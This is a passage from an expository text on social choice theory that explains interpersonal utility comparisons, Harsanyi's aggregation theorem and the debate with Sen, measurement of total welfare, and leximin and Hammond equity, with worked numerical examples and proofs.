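According to Gonczarowski and Segev, Arrow called this kind of rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because options that are worse for everyone can affect its result. They propose measuring each person's range only over the Pareto frontier, which consists of the options (including lotteries) from which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. They prove that six conditions determine the resulting measure up to a choice of unit. This measure restores the tie in the third row of the table, because z is worse for both people than either x or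 y and is therefore excluded. It doesn't fix the second row, where z is the best outcome for the first person and therefore stays on the frontier.

Setting everyone's range to 1 is a value judgement that everyone has an equal stake in the decision. With only two outcomes, each person gives 1 to the outcome they prefer and 0 to the other, so relative utilitarianism becomes majority voting. In Pearce's example, the four children therefore get their extra toys. Setting equal ranges may be fair when we know nothing about people's stakes, but it doesn't measure them.

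Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring happiness in units of the smallest increase that a person can perceive. This unit doesn't depend on which outcomes are available. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* uses the idea to derive an unweighted sum of utilities. The derivation requires that an improvement perceived by at least half of the people outweighs a loss that the others can't perceive. We might learn from experiments how many perceptible steps separate two outcomes for someone, which would partly meet Robbins's demand for a test. But we would still have to assume that one person's step is worth as much as another's. Someone who makes finer distinctions passes through more steps between misery and bliss, and it isn't obvious that this makes her misery matter more.

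### Measuring everyone against the same transfer

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for the "outside thing" that Luce and Raiffa could not find. They define a change in outcomes without referring to anyone's preferences, and use it as a measuring stick for everyone. In their simplest example, outcomes are bundles of two goods, and each person s has a utility function of the form

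uˢ(x₁, x₂) = vˢ(x₂) + x₁.

Economists call such functions quasilinear. People may value the second good differently, but giving anyone t more units of the first good raises that person's utility by t. If a policy lowers one person's utility by 3 and raises another's by 5, we can express both changes in units of the first good.

The measuring stick doesn't have to be a physical good. It can be any smooth family of transfers φₜ that turn one outcome into another, provided that φ₀ changes nothing and that applying φₜ and then φₜ′ has the same effect as applying φₜ₊ₜ′. A profile is comparable if one such family satisfies

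uˢ(φₜ(x)) = uˢ(x) + t

for every person s, every outcome x and every feasible t. One possible transfer multiplies all the quantities in a bundle by eᵗ, so a t of 0.01 adds about 1% to everything.

Some profiles have no such transfer. If two people rank all outcomes alike but one's utility is the square root of the other's, no change can keep raising both utilities by equal amounts. And if some outcome cannot be changed to everyone's benefit, no choice of utility functions will make the profile comparable. Three selfish people dividing a fixed cake are in this position, because no new division gives all three more. To get a common unit, the planner would have to include cakes of other sizes among the outcomes.

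Arrow once said he had no objection to adding utilities "if there's something to add". For comparable profiles, Caradonna and Raines prove that a social welfare functional satisfies independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and invariance under cardinal unit comparability if and only if it ranks outcomes by the sum of utilities. Earlier theorems of this kind assumed unit comparability, but here the common transfer gives a reason for it.

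But there are usually many possible transfers, and the choice between them can change the ranking. Suppose the outcomes are lotteries over a small, a medium and a large sum of money. The first person's utilities for the three sums are 0, 0.2 and 1, and the second person's are 0, 0.8 and 1. Lottery A gives the three sums probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, so the expected utilities are 0.26 for the first person and 0.74 for the second. Lottery B's probabilities are 50%, 10% and 40%, so the expected utilities are 0.42 and 0.48.

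| What the transfer does | Resulting rule | A | B | Better lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves probability from the small sum to the large one | Relative utilitarianism | 1.00 | 0.90 | A |
| Moves probability from the small sum to the middling one | Weighted sum | 2.23 | 2.70 | B |
| Raises the chances of the middling and large sums by the same percentage | Nash product | 0.192 | 0.202 | B |

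Moving probability from the small sum to the large one raises both expected utilities equally, so we can add them without rescaling. Moving it to the middling sum raises the second person's expected utility four times as much as the first person's. To make the increases equal, we divide the first person's utility by 0.2 and the second's by 0.8, which gives the first person four times the weight. The result is one of the weighted sums that Harsanyi's theorem allows. The last transfer raises both expected utilities by the same percentage, so it raises their logarithms by the same amount. Adding the logarithms ranks lotteries in the same order as the Nash product, which multiplies the utilities.

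Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and the Nash product are therefore all sums of comparable utilities and differ only in the unit. Caradonna and Raines prove that when people's preferences are varied enough, the only other possibilities are mixtures of these kinds of transfer. This excludes, for example, adding the square roots of expected utilities.

The choice of unit also affects policy. In one of their examples, a planner must raise a fixed amount of revenue by increasing the price of one of two goods. Three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and the richest spends 80% of its income on the first good. A common approach adds up money metric utilities, the amounts households would need to spend at fixed reference prices to be as well off as they are now. The total loss is then 1.55 if the first price rises and 1.31 if the second does, so the planner should raise the second. If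 the unit is instead an equal percentage increase in everything a household consumes, the losses are 0.65 and 0.88, so the planner should raise the first. No common transfer justifies adding the money metric utilities in this case. Still, the percentage unit counts a 1% loss the same for a rich household as for a poor one, and one can reasonably object to that.

Whether a common transfer exists depends on people's preferences. Caradonna and Raines concede that choosing among several such transfers requires further economic or normative considerations, and they do not claim to measure what people feel. Robbins's visitor could accept that a transfer raises everyone's number by 1 and still insist that his increase represents ten times as much satisfaction as someone else's.

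### Building a measure from attributes and preferences

Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, define a person's *history* in an outcome as their attributes, such as income, health and lifespan, together with their preferences over those attributes. A well-being measure assigns a number to each history. Under Adler and Decancq's Same History Principle, two people with the same attributes and preferences are equally well off. Under their Deference Principle, if Philippe and Stacey have the same preferences and both prefer his attributes to hers, Philippe is better off. A planner who disagreed would be overriding a view that Philippe and Stacey share. Adler and Decancq apply these principles only after correcting preferences based on inconsistency or misinformation, and possibly sadistic ones too, so they make value judgements before comparing anyone's well-being.

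These principles don't settle comparisons between people with different preferences. One way to make such comparisons is to calculate each person's equivalent income, which is the income that, combined with a reference level of health, would be just as good for them as their present situation. Suppose two people have the same illness. One earns £30,000 and would give up to £10,000 to be healthy, while the other earns £24,000 and would give up to £2,000. With good health as the reference, their equivalent incomes are £20,000 and £22,000, so the second person counts as better off. With the illness as the reference, their equivalent incomes are their actual incomes, so the first person counts as better off. Both calculations respect each person's preferences, so the choice of reference level needs some other basis.

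If utility measures feeling, Jevons's unusually susceptible mind is a counterexample to the Same History Principle, because two people could have the same history and feel very different things. Adding happiness to the list of attributes would solve this only if we could already compare happiness between people. The principle makes more sense as a decision to ignore differences that nobody can detect, which is a value judgement, though a reasonable one for a government.

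### Reading comparisons off society's choices

Mononen looks for comparisons of people's welfare in society's ranking of outcomes rather than in individual preferences. If society ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of utilities, we can't recover these comparisons from the ranking. Doubling one person's utilities and halving that person's weight leaves every sum unchanged, so we can't tell whether society considers the person's gains large or just gives them a lot of weight.

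The comparisons are easier to see if society gives more weight to whoever is worse off. Suppose it ranks outcomes by half the lowest utility plus half the average. With two people, the worse-off person has a weight of 3/4 and the other 1/4. While the first person is worse off, society will accept a loss of up to 3 for the second in return for a gain of 1 for the first. Once the first person is better off, it will accept a loss of at most 1/3. The rate changes at the point where society treats the two as equally well off.

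Mononen proves a general result for rules that rank outcomes by the lowest of several weighted averages of people's utilities. If every redistribution between people changes social welfare in at least one situation, society's ranking determines everyone's utilities except for a common choice of unit and zero point, which amounts to cardinal full comparability. Among rules that mix the lowest utility with the average, only utilitarianism, which uses the average alone, fails the redistribution condition.

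The proof assumes that individuals follow expected utility theory but that society may depart from it when lotteries involve trade-offs between people. Peter Diamond gave a reason for such departures in 1967. Suppose that only one of two people can receive a benefit, and society is indifferent about who gets it. Expected utility theory then requires society to be indifferent between giving it directly to one of them and tossing a coin, although the coin toss seems fairer.

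The comparisons that Mononen recovers describe a society's ranking of outcomes, but not necessarily anyone's actual welfare. A society that shared the visitor's view of caste would reveal its comparisons just as clearly. A planner who is still deciding how to rank the outcomes has no ranking to recover comparisons from.

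## Utilitarianism: adding comparable gains and losses

Under cardinal unit comparability, a planner can compare one person's gain with another's loss, but can't tell which of them is worse off. D’Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977 that a social welfare functional satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, strong Pareto, anonymity (treating people alike) and invariance under cardinal unit comparability if and only if it is utilitarian, ranking outcomes by the sum of utilities. They adapted the proof from a theorem by John Milnor about decisions under uncertainty, in which possible states of the world take the place of people.

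### The proof on numbers

Independence and strong Pareto imply that a single ordering of lists generates every social ranking, so we only need to compare lists. Take (3, 9) and (5, 7), which both add up to 12. Unit comparability lets us subtract a different number from each person's utilities without changing the ranking, as long as we subtract the same number for that person in both outcomes. Subtracting 3 from the first person's utilities and 7 from the second's leaves (0, 2) and (2, 0). These tie by anonymity, so (3, 9) and (5, 7) tie as well.

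With more people we may have to repeat the procedure. Here it is for two lists that add up to 15:

| Step | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 5, 9) | (4, 4, 7) |
| Subtract 1, 4 and 7 | (0, 1, 2) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Put each list in increasing order | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 3) |
| Subtract 0, 0 and 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Put each list in increasing order | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

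Neither step affects how the two lists compare, because anonymity permits the reordering and unit comparability permits the subtraction. The two totals also stay equal. After the first subtraction, each later subtraction turns at least one more positive number into 0, so the lists must eventually become identical.

Strong Pareto extends the ranking to lists with unequal totals. The lists (4, 14) and (9, 9) tie because both add up to 18. Since (4, 16) is better than (4, 14) for the second person and no worse for the first, it also ranks above (9, 9).

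Anonymity makes one person's gain count as much as another's. If we replace it with continuity, we get weighted utilitarianism, which adds up utilities after multiplying each person's by a fixed positive weight. Because we are free to shift each person's utilities, only gains and losses can matter. If a gain of 1 for the first person just makes up for a loss of 3 for the second, it must do so however well off they are, and a gain of 2 must make up for a loss of 6. The first person then has three times the second's weight. With weights of 3 and 1, (4, 16) scores 28 and (9, 9) scores 36. Under weak Pareto, some weights can be zero, and a person who has all the weight is a dictator.

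### Harsanyi's argument from risk

The early utilitarians gave little argument for adding gains and losses. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone it affects, but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham's work to justify summing in particular. Harsanyi offered a justification in 1955 with his aggregation theorem, which uses no invariance requirement.

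The theorem is about prospects, which assign probabilities to possible outcomes. Harsanyi assumed that each person and society rank prospects according to expected utility theory. Such a ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others never changes which is better. His remaining assumption, *ex ante Pareto*, applies strong Pareto before anyone knows the outcome, so a prospect that is better for someone and worse for no one is socially better. These assumptions imply that society ranks prospects by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities.

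*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives a proof that needs little more than two coin tosses. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so we can assign a banana utility 1 and a coconut utility 0 for each of them. Ann finds an apple exactly as good as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, so an apple has utility 0.6 for her. Suppose the same method gives a strawberry utility 0.5 for Bob. We set social utility at 1 when both get bananas and 0 when both get coconuts. We want to find the social utility of Ann getting an apple and Bob getting a strawberry.

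| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Second toss | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Ex ante Pareto implies that the tosses are equally good, so society's expected utility must be the same for both. The social utility of the apple and strawberry together is therefore the sum of the social utilities of the two outcomes in the second toss.

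If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, society has to agree with Ann about her own fruit. Suppose a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob has social utility 0.7. Then an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob has 60% of that, or 0.42. The coin-toss argument also applies to bananas, so the social utility of a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob must be 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. A coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob has half of that, or 0.15. An apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob therefore has social utility 0.42 + 0.15 = 0.57, which is the sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

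Harsanyi didn't assume that we can compare Ann's gains with Bob's, but the weights amount to such a comparison, because they make Ann's step from a coconut to a banana count more than twice as much as Bob's. His assumptions don't determine the weights. Blackorby and colleagues obtain equal weights by considering many profiles instead of one and adding an anonymity assumption.

Diamond challenged the social use of expected utility theory with the example of a coin toss, which seems fairer than simply giving a benefit to one of two people. Philippe Mongin and d'Aspremont objected to ex ante Pareto, arguing that people have authority over their own tastes but not over the facts. Two people may both favour a bet with each other because each expects to win, and a planner who knows the odds has little reason to defer to them.

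### What Harsanyi's utilities measure

Even if we accept its assumptions, the theorem may not be about welfare. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles, using the method of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Sen objected in 1977 that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", only linearity, because these utilities need not measure how well off anyone is.

In the running example, suppose people's welfare is (4, 16) in x and (9, 9) in y. Suppose also that everyone is cautious, so the utility that predicts their choices among gambles is the square root of their welfare. Harsanyi's sum of utilities, with equal weights, is then 6 in both x and y. But total welfare is 20 in x and 18 in y, so a classical utilitarian would choose x.

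Weymark made a related point in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, first published in 1991. The axioms of expected utility theory describe only a ranking of prospects. We usually represent this ranking by assigning each prospect its expected utility, but if those numbers are positive, their squares would give the same ranking. If we used the squares, we would have to add their square roots to get the same social ranking, so the plain sum depends on our choice of numbers.

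Sen had already set out his view in 1976, in an imaginary dialogue. One speaker judges by introspection how large the gaps in people's welfare are, and sees no need to derive these judgments from choices. Harsanyi replied in 1977 that if we use the utilities from gambles to represent people's interests when we choose policies, refusing to call those utilities welfare is a "camouflage operation".

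Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory. She compares it to the size of cubic packages, where we all agree which of two is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume. If it was similarly unclear what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice another, Harsanyi was free to define this using preferences between gambles, much as physicists had to decide what "mass" would mean after relativity. Greaves may be right about the meaning of "well-being", but her argument helps less with the practical question, because a planner who has both people's preferences between gambles and their ratings of their own happiness still has to decide which numbers to add.

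In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer Sen without redefining welfare. They begin with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and assume that she can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, she must also rank the riskless outcomes by a weighted sum of the utilities that people reveal through gambles, and the two rankings have to agree.

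If those utilities were the square roots of welfare, with equal weights, the rankings would disagree. (4, 16) and (10, 10) have the same total welfare, but their square roots add up to 6 and about 6.3. In general, agreement requires a function f of total welfare and a function fᵢ of each person's welfare zᵢ such that

f(z₁ + … + zₙ) = f₁(z₁) + … + fₙ(zₙ).

If people's welfare can vary independently enough, the only increasing solutions are straight lines with a common slope. The weighted utilities therefore measure welfare in a different unit and with different zero points. Any other observer who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare, possibly with unequal weights.

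Harsanyi's argument depends mostly on the assumption about lotteries, which a follower of Sen can reject. Suppose again that everyone is cautious and prefers a welfare of 9.5 for certain to an even chance of 4 or 16. The gamble has the higher expected welfare, 10, so a utilitarian who maximises expected total welfare would choose it for everyone, against their unanimous preference, and would therefore have to give up ex ante Pareto. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that Harsanyi meant his conditions to apply to any reasonable social ranking, including a utilitarian one. That makes Harsanyi's position coherent, but it won't persuade someone who thinks welfare matters more than people's attitudes to risk.

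Other defenders, including John Broome and Mathias Risse, have appealed to measurement theory. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark conceded that they had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he did not accept their conclusion.

### Whether welfare can be added at all

Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, raises a more basic doubt about whether well-being can be added across lives at all. It may be like temperature, since two rooms at 2 degrees Celsius do not have a total temperature of 4 degrees. Philosophers often write as if it were like milk in bottles, with each life containing some amount and a population containing the total.

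Utilitarianism can rank outcomes for a fixed group without a genuine zero for welfare, because it only needs to add gains and losses. If we choose (4, 16) over (9, 9), the first person loses 5 and the second gains 7, so the sum is higher. Comparing groups of different sizes does require a genuine zero. The total for (9, 9, 3) is 21, which is higher than the 18 for (9, 9). But if we subtract 5 from each person's welfare number, the totals become 6 and 8, and the ranking reverses. Without a genuine zero, we can't say whether adding the third person increases the sum.

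*Extensive measurement* is the standard way to establish such a zero. It applies when we can join objects so that the whole measures the sum of its parts. For example, the length of two rods laid end to end is the sum of their lengths. This requires that the ranking by length be complete and transitive, that the grouping of rods not matter when we join several, that adding the same rod to two others never change which is longer, and that no rod be infinitely longer than another. These conditions guarantee a ratio scale on which joining corresponds to addition. An object measures zero if joining it to something else makes no difference. Hardness has no such scale. On the Mohs scale, the values for topaz (8) and gypsum (2) add up to the value for diamond (10), but we can't combine topaz and gypsum into something as hard as diamond.

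Joining has no obvious meaning for welfare, and Nebel considers several possibilities. We could join stretches of a life, one after another. But then a life that gets steadily better would be no better than one with the same stretches in reverse order, and enough barely worthwhile stretches would outweigh any wonderful life. We could instead put whole lives side by side in a population and ask how good the population is. That assumes the goodness of a population is the sum of its members' welfare, which egalitarians deny, though many of them also care about the total.

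Another possibility is that one person lives several lives in turn, say Britney Spears's and then Napoleon's, without remembering the earlier ones. This depends on a controversial view of personal identity, and it implies that a good life gets better each time someone repeats it. Nebel's most promising proposal combines the basic facts that are good or bad for people. It allows a life to be more than the sum of its parts, but it requires that one person could enjoy goods equivalent to those of any number of people, without the goods affecting each other's value. Nebel leaves open whether welfare has a sum.

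We can picture the outcomes in Nebel's later paper, *Extensive measurement in social choice*, as histories that may follow one another. The paper assumes that each person's welfare in a combined history is the sum of their welfare in its parts, and that we can compare welfare across people. Nebel proves that a social ranking satisfies weak Pareto, anonymity and a suitable independence condition, and is itself extensively measurable, if and only if it ranks outcomes by total welfare. The result covers groups of different sizes, so it distinguishes total from average welfare, which the 1977 theorem cannot do. Without comparisons between people, a corresponding set of conditions leaves only dictatorship.

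The argument depends heavily on the requirement that the social ranking be extensively measurable. An egalitarian might prefer a future that gives two people (2, 2) to one that gives them (4, 0). But if the past gave them (0, 4), their lifetime totals would be (2, 6) and (4, 4), and the egalitarian would prefer the other future. Extensive measurement forbids this reversal, because adding the same past to both futures must not change which is better. The requirement is therefore not neutral towards people who care about equality over whole lives. Nebel suggests in its defence that the past should matter only through its effects on people now or later, but he regards the question as open.

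### Indifference to distribution

The most common objection to utilitarianism is that it ignores how welfare is distributed. It ranks (0, 20) equal to (10, 10) and above (9, 9). D'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem doesn't show that impartiality alone requires this because, as they note, its invariance requirement already contains the indifference to distribution. The gap between the two people is 6 in (3, 9) and 2 in (5, 7), which an egalitarian would count in favour of (5, 7). The invariance requirement lets us subtract 3 from the first person's welfare and 7 from the second's in both lists. This gives (0, 2) and (2, 0), which are mirror images with equal gaps. The subtraction is legitimate only if there was no fact about the size of the original gaps. A planner who can tell who is worse off has no reason to accept it, and once levels count too, leximin becomes an alternative to the sum.

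Harsanyi's argument doesn't depend on forbidding comparisons of levels. In the first coin toss, Ann and Bob either both get a fruit they like or both get coconuts. In the second, one of them always gets a fruit they like and the other gets a coconut. An egalitarian might prefer the first toss because its outcomes are equal, but ex ante Pareto makes the two tosses equally good because each person has the same chances in both. The indifference to distribution here follows from the moral claim that a pattern across people can't matter if it makes no difference to anyone's prospects. This is a serious argument, though prioritarians also have reasons to reject it when risk is involved. It concerns only the utilities that people reveal through gambles. If these are the square roots of welfare, Harsanyi's rule is averse to inequality in welfare itself.

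Utilitarians can also reply that being indifferent to how welfare is distributed doesn't make them indifferent to how income is distributed. If each extra pound does less for a person the more they have, as in the argument that Robbins attacked, then dividing a fixed total income equally gives the greatest sum of utility among people who benefit equally from the same income. Suppose two people share an income of 100, and each person's utility is the square root of their income. An equal division gives a total utility of about 14.1, and a division of 80 and 20 gives about 13.4. Blackorby and colleagues add that utilitarianism can also support provision for special needs, for example when a wheelchair does more for the person who needs it than the money would do for anyone else.

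The reply works only when the people who have less also gain more from an extra pound. Suppose the second person has an illness and so gets only half as much utility as the first from any income. The equal division now produces a total of about 10.6, while giving 80 to the healthy person and 20 to the ill one produces about 11.2, the highest total possible. The ill person would be worse off even with equal incomes, and maximising the sum gives her only a fifth of the money.

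## Leximin: priority to the worst off by comparing levels

A planner who can compare levels of utility can identify the worst off and give them priority. The simplest rule of this kind is *maximin*, which ranks outcomes by the lowest utility in each. It ignores everyone except the worst off, so Sen proposed a refinement in 1970 and named it *leximin*. This rule compares the lowest utilities in two outcomes, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on, just as alphabetical order compares the second letters of two words only if the first letters match.

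| First list | Second list | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 9, 16) | (4, 9, 20) | tie | second |
| (4, 9, 16) | (16, 4, 10) | tie | second |
| (4, 50, 60) | (5, 6, 7) | second | second |

Maximin's tie in the first row violates strong Pareto, which leximin always satisfies. If some people gain and nobody loses, the reordered list is higher in at least one position and lower in none, so it is higher at the first position where the lists differ, and leximin prefers it. The second row shows that leximin compares positions, not particular people. The second list in increasing order is (4, 10, 16), which is higher than (4, 9, 16) in the second position.

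Maximin also violates separability. In an example from Endriss's *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2010), maximin ranks (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5) equally because the first person has the lowest utility, 1, in both. If we raise that person's utility to 11 in both, the lowest utilities become 7 and 3, so maximin ranks the first list higher. Leximin ranks the first list higher in both cases.

### Why leximin has no formula

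Leximin violates continuity, so no continuous formula can represent it. If utility can be any real number, no discontinuous formula can represent it either.

No formula can represent leximin. If one did, it would have to give (t, t + 2) a higher value than (t, t + 1) for every real number t, which leaves a gap between the two values. If s is larger than t, both values for s must lie above both values for t, because the worst-off person has more. The gaps for different numbers therefore never overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so each real number would have a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

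The problem disappears when utility has only finitely many levels. Endriss describes weighted sums that approach leximin as the weights on higher positions shrink. If utilities are whole numbers from 0 to 100, we can multiply the lowest by 1, the second lowest by 1/101, the third lowest by 1/101², and so on, and add the results. A gain of 1 in any position then outweighs the largest possible losses in all higher positions combined, so the sum gives exactly the leximin ranking.

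Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity axioms*, report that with infinitely many generations and more than three levels, no formula can satisfy both strong Pareto and Hammond equity, the principle behind leximin. But they construct an explicit ranking for levels such as 0, 1, 2 and so on. It checks which generations are above 0, then which are above 1, and so on, and the first difference decides. If the levels can descend forever, as the negative whole numbers do, a ranking that satisfies Hammond equity and even weak Pareto exists only if certain sets exist that no one can construct explicitly.

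### A principle about two people

*Hammond equity*, which Peter Hammond proposed in 1976, applies when a better-off person loses, a worse-off person gains but remains the worse off of the two, and no one else is affected. It requires the new outcome to be at least as good as the old one. The more familiar Pigou-Dalton principle applies to such a change only if the gain equals the loss, as in a move from (4, 16) to (6, 14). Hammond equity also applies to a move from (4, 16) to (5, 6), where the second person loses 10 so that the first can gain 1. It sets no limit on the ratio of loss to gain, which d'Aspremont and Gevers call controversial in their 2002 survey.

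Under independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, a social welfare functional satisfies Hammond equity if and only if it is leximin. Hammond proved the main part of this result and credited Steven Strasnick with earlier work on it. D'Aspremont and Gevers included a version in their 1977 paper, with a stricter principle that requires the change to be an improvement. The theorem needs no invariance requirement, so it applies even when a planner knows the exact size of every gain and loss, although a planner who accepts Hammond equity has no use for that information.

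The proof starts with two people. We want to show that (5, 6) is better than (4, 16). Hammond equity implies only that it is at least as good, so we compare both with a third list, (4.4, 4.6). By Hammond equity, (4.4, 4.6) is at least as good as (4, 16), because the worse-off person has gained and is still worse off than the other. By strong Pareto, (5, 6) is better than (4.4, 4.6), because both people have more. Therefore (5, 6) is better than (4, 16).

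Someone might accept this for two people but refuse to let one person outweigh a crowd. D'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, considers restricting leximin to conflicts between a few people in this way, and shows that the restriction doesn't work. Suppose one person has a utility of 1 and a thousand others have 100 each. A policy would raise the one person to 2 and lower all the others to 3. We can get there by changing two people at a time:

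| Step | The one person | First of the others | Second of the others | Last of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.0009 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.0018 | 3 | 3 | 100 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Finish | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At each of the thousand steps, the worst-off person gains 0.0009 and one other person loses 97. Hammond equity implies that none of these steps makes things worse. A final step then gives the worst-off person 0.1 and takes nothing from anyone, which is an improvement by strong Pareto. Since the ranking is transitive, the final outcome is better than the first. The same would be true with a million others, because we could divide the gain into smaller pieces.

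The same method proves the theorem for any two lists. We use anonymity to arrange both in increasing order and find the first position where they differ. The person in that position gains in small steps, and at each step we lower one of the people above to their final level. Strong Pareto then justifies the remaining gains. If the two lists are identical after reordering, they tie by anonymity.

Limiting priority to people who are deprived doesn't avoid this result either, at least if we define deprivation relative to the average. D'Aspremont and Gevers describe a 1999 theorem by Bertil Tungodden, in which the worst-off person affected by a choice has priority only if their utility is below some fixed fraction of the average. If the fraction is a tenth, a person with 8 isn't deprived in (8, 100), where the average is 54. But they are deprived in (8, 1,000,000), so the limited principle makes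 (8.5, 9) at least as good as (8, 1,000,000). By strong Pareto, (9, 10) is better than (8.5, 9), and (8, 1,000,000) is better than (8, 100). It follows that (9, 10) is better than (8, 100). Because raising the second person's utility can make the first count as deprived, the worst-off person ends up with priority even when they aren't deprived. Tungodden's theorem fails if the definition uses the median instead of the average.

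### Leximin or its mirror image

Leximin can also be derived from an assumption about what the planner knows, instead of a principle of equity. Suppose the planner has only ordinal level comparability, so that applying a common increasing function to everyone's utilities leaves the ranking unchanged. We keep independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, and add separability. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that only leximin and *leximax* satisfy all these conditions. Leximax compares the best-off positions first and moves down the list to break ties.

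The proof uses the earlier choice between (5, 6) and (4, 16), where the worse-off person prefers the first list and the better-off person prefers the second. A common increasing function can turn the four utilities, 4 < 5 < 6 < 16, into any other four numbers in the same order, such as 1 < 2 < 3 < 100. The planner must therefore settle every conflict of this form in the same way, however much each person stands to gain or lose. Anonymity makes it irrelevant who the two people are, and separability makes everyone else's utilities irrelevant.

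(5, 6) and (4, 16) can't tie. If they did, (4.5, 6) would also have to tie with (4, 16), because replacing 5 with 4.5 doesn't change the order of the four numbers. But then (5, 6) would tie with (4.5, 6), which violates strong Pareto. So the rule must either favor the worse-off person in every such conflict or favor the better-off person in every one. If it favors the worse-off person, it satisfies the strict form of Hammond equity and must be leximin. If it favors the better-off person, the same argument in reverse shows that it must be leximax.

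A *minimal equity* condition excludes leximax. D'Aspremont's version requires only that, in at least one conflict of this kind, siding with the worse-off person does not make things worse. Together with the other conditions, this is enough to settle every such conflict in favour of the worse off, including the one with a thousand losers.

Utilitarianism also satisfies minimal equity, separability, independence, strong Pareto and anonymity. The two theorems therefore differ only in whether the planner can compare gains or levels, a conclusion d'Aspremont calls "disturbing". It would be odd to decide how much to sacrifice for the worst off based on which facts are easier to collect. D'Aspremont and Gevers considered the argument that leximin is easier to apply because it needs only comparisons of levels, but they thought any such advantage was illusory once we allow comparisons between people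 at all.

The theorem also changes how we should understand the case with a thousand losers. A common increasing function can leave 1 and 100 unchanged while turning 2 into 99 and 3 into 99.99. The policy then raises one person from 1 to 99 and lowers each of the others from 100 to 99.99, which looks well worth doing. A planner with only ordinal level comparability can't distinguish this case from the original one, so leximin and any other rule that uses only this information would give the same answer in both. We can find the original case outrageous only if we know that the losses are large, and someone who knows this needs a moral reason to accept leximin.

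### Rules that follow one position

If we drop separability and require continuity, a planner who compares only levels has other options. Gevers and Roberts showed in the late 1970s that, under anonymity and weak Pareto, one fixed position in the utility order must be decisive, whether the lowest, the second lowest, the median or any other. A list with more utility in that position is better, whatever the utilities in the other positions. Continuity then makes two lists tie if they are equal in that position. Maximin is the rule for the lowest position.

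An example with two people shows why the planner can't balance one position against another. Balancing would mean treating some loss at the bottom as exactly worth some gain at the top, for example by ranking (4, 16) equal to (9, 9). But a common increasing function can keep 4 and 16 where they are and move 9 to 10, so (4, 16) would also have to tie with (10, 10). Then (9, 9) would tie with (10, 10), which violates weak Pareto. The earlier proof of dictatorship uses the same argument, but with individuals instead of positions.

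The median rule can give strange results. It ranks (1, 50, 60) above (40, 45, 100) because 50 is more than 45, even though the worst-off person has 1 instead of 40. Endriss notes that this rule often agrees with utilitarianism when utilities are evenly spread, but is "blind" to people who are extremely well or badly off. Ranking outcomes by the utility of the best-off person seems even less fair, though he suggests it may suit a group of agents when only one of them needs to achieve its goal.

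To get maximin from this family, Roberts adds the condition that people with lower utility count at least as much as people with higher utility. D'Aspremont's weaker condition wouldn't be enough, because the median rule also satisfies it. Under that rule, the person in the median position wins conflicts with people who have higher utility.

None of these rules is separable. With comparisons of levels alone, a planner who treats people anonymously and respects weak Pareto must therefore choose between continuity and separability. Maximin is continuous but lets unaffected people influence the ranking, while leximin ignores unaffected people but can reverse its ranking after a tiny change in someone's welfare.

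### Harsanyi's objections

John Rawls brought maximin into the debate about justice with *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. He asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or social position. Harsanyi had used a similar device before Rawls, but had assumed that people would maximise expected utility (Harsanyi 1975, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*). Rawls's choosers instead make the worst position they might end up in as good as possible.

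Harsanyi thought this was an irrational way to handle risk. Suppose you live in New York and have two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job, you have to fly there, and there is a tiny chance the plane will crash. Under maximin, you compare the worst results, a bad job and death, so you stay in New York however small the chance of a crash. If you always reasoned this way, you couldn't cross a street or drive over a bridge.

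This works against maximin as a rule for personal decisions, and so against one argument for applying it to society. It doesn't refute leximin as a ranking of outcomes, because the theorems above involve no risk. When you take the flight, you accept a small chance of death for the sake of your own career, but in the case with a thousand losers, rejecting the policy benefits those thousand people while someone else stays at 1.

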